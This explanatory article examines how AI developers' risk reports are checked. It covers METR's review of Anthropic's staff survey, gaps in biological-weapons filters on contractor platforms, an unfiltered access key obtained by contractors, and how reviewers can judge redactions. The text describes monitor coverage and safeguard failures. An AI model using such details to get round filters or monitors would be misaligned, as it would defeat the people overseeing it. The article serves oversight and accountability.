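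Incident counts also depend on how hard the company looks for them. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that one of the company's cybersecurity test incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If Anthropic had forecast no such incidents for the spring, the forecast would have looked correct until that review. Better monitoring can also make the count rise while the true rate falls. A developer that predicts minor incidents well may still be wrong about catastrophes, which can have different causes.

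Someone with access to a company's records can check claims about safeguards without waiting for an incident. In August, for instance, Anthropic wrote that one of its monitors covers a quarter of the potentially impactful actions that models take in the most common coding tools, and that staff read around 50 of the most concerning cases a week. An auditor could compare both figures with the logs. Anthropic also promises in its policy to keep to the safeguards a risk report describes or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later risk report.

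### METR's review of the automated research rating

Reviewers can also examine the evidence for a rating before anyone knows whether it was right. In a review published in May 2026, METR did this for Anthropic's February rating of "very low" for automated research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

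METR obtained the questions and found that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 0.1%, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted a larger sample. Its earlier research had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

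Five of the sixteen initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR called this a significant problem with how the company presented its evidence.

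Following up only on the worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. If four people misread the question, and two answer too high and two too low, the follow-up corrects only the high answers. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed its staff hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also thought the wording might have encouraged low answers, because the key question appeared under a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

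METR also found gaps in the argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development, without showing that automation would become dangerous in AI research first. It also considered only full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

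METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had only had the evidence in the original report.

Anthropic responded by giving METR more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR considered this evidence meaningful but still insufficient without outside evidence. METR also expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey, and published an updated review that left out its objection to that description, alongside the original. Both versions criticize the answer options and the wider argument.

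The case shows that a company can reach a sound conclusion from a poor assessment. Anthropic wrote the questions, chose whom to follow up with and summarised the answers, and the problems METR found mostly made the model look safer. A reader who saw only the summary could not have noticed any of this. The survey also gave the company a poor baseline for measuring change. By August, according to thezvi, a substantial number of its engineers were saying models could replace junior staff within several months. With percentages from February, Anthropic could have shown how far opinion had moved.

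METR's independence had limits too. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it did not, and it removed nothing from the text. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a review.

### Eleven months without filters

METR could criticise the survey because Anthropic had disclosed it. The February report gave readers no similar reason to question the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters, because the company had not considered the platforms involved as a source of risk.

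Anthropic uses these platforms to collect feedback on its models from outside contractors. The filters blocked nothing on these platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with the filters, until April 2026. The Next Web reports that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so staff had no record of suspicious conversations to review. Outside vendors vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic now thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor as a red-teamer, someone who deliberately tries to get harmful answers from a model.

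After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is good evidence about the 62 but weaker evidence about the red-teaming, where an attacker would have had the best excuse for asking dangerous questions. If the 30 came from those 378, the whole group could still include up to about 35 harmful conversations, even with nothing wrong found in the 30. Staff would also have missed any conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

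Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did no harm, partly because most of the conversations were short and it argues that an attacker would need dozens of answers. The chance of similar undiscovered gaps still counted against its February rating, which it changed from "very low" to "low". Anthropic says it disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The Next Web knew of no rival that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so ranking companies by the failures they admit would penalise Anthropic for looking for failures in its safeguards.

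Other safeguards had failed as well. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Anthropic also found that filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data had been misconfigured for several model generations without anyone noticing.

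The contractor case shows a strength and a weakness of self-assessment. Anthropic had the access to find the gap, which an outsider with only the February report could not have discovered, and it published the result even though this made its earlier report look worse. But for months the company had based its risk ratings on a false belief about where its filters were running, and readers did not learn of the error until August, four months after the gap had closed.

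A developer could catch this kind of error more quickly by sending harmless imitations of dangerous requests through every route to its models each day and publishing the share its filters blocked. That would work only if the developer had a complete list of the routes, and Anthropic's February list did not include the contractor platforms.

### What outside readers do not see

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting biological evaluations proposes three tiers of disclosure, based on discussions with experts and among its member companies.

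| Tier | Who receives the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, techniques used to improve a model's performance |
| 3 | Those responsible for dealing with the problem, such as the developer and sometimes a government | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test questions |

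The main reason for withholding information is security. Some details, such as a working method for getting past a filter, would directly help an attacker. Publicity can also alert people to a form of misuse they had not considered, which the Forum calls an attention hazard. The Forum suggests sharing a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as twelve months.

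Experts disagreed about how much to publish on the techniques used to improve a model's performance. Many wanted to make them public because readers need them to interpret a low score, but the experts did not agree enough to put them in the first tier. The Forum suggests that developers could at least publish how many hours they spent.

The right tier can also depend on the result. Some experts want developers to publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, so that outsiders can check the claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This makes sense for security, but it leaves the public with the least evidence about the most dangerous models. Because full threat models belong in the second tier, public readers also may not know which attack a test was meant to represent.

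Even a report without redactions can leave out important evidence. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in the section on automated research. Yet the section relied substantially on unpublished material, including the staff survey, which the public saw only in summary.

### How a reviewer can judge a redaction

A reviewer who has read the redacted passages can say whether they matter without revealing them. Anthropic (2025) removed passages from its pilot sabotage report that could help people misuse its models or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing them. It showed the full text to METR and an internal team and asked both to comment on the redactions. METR (2026) also received the unredacted sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

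Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers should describe the general scope of the redactions, say whether they accept the company's reasons for them, and judge whether it has balanced its own interests fairly against the public's. They should also say whether any redacted passage is material to their disagreements with the report. That last judgement is especially useful because readers can learn from it whether the public version is enough to settle a dispute.

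Evaluators can make similar statements about their own reports. METR stated in its report on four AI companies that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. SecureBio promises to say whether its redactions materially affect its findings and does not let developers remove results because they are unfavourable.

One redaction in Anthropic's August report does seem to matter. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. After a 24-minute review, the model called the draft candid and largely faithful. But it objected that Anthropic had completely removed an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, and argued that the company could have published a less specific account. Anthropic called the criticism fair but published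 the report without such an account. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but only from a review by one of the models under assessment.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a report only if the report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its redactions prevent readers from meaningfully assessing the conclusions. The company's leaders, its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions do this, although at least 200 employees see the full report and can object. The Trust can request a review at any time, but had not done so for the August report.

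A reviewer of redactions can assess only what the company has written down. The full February report would not have revealed the gap in the filters, because Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms when it wrote it. Reviewers would also need to test the company's systems to find an error like that.
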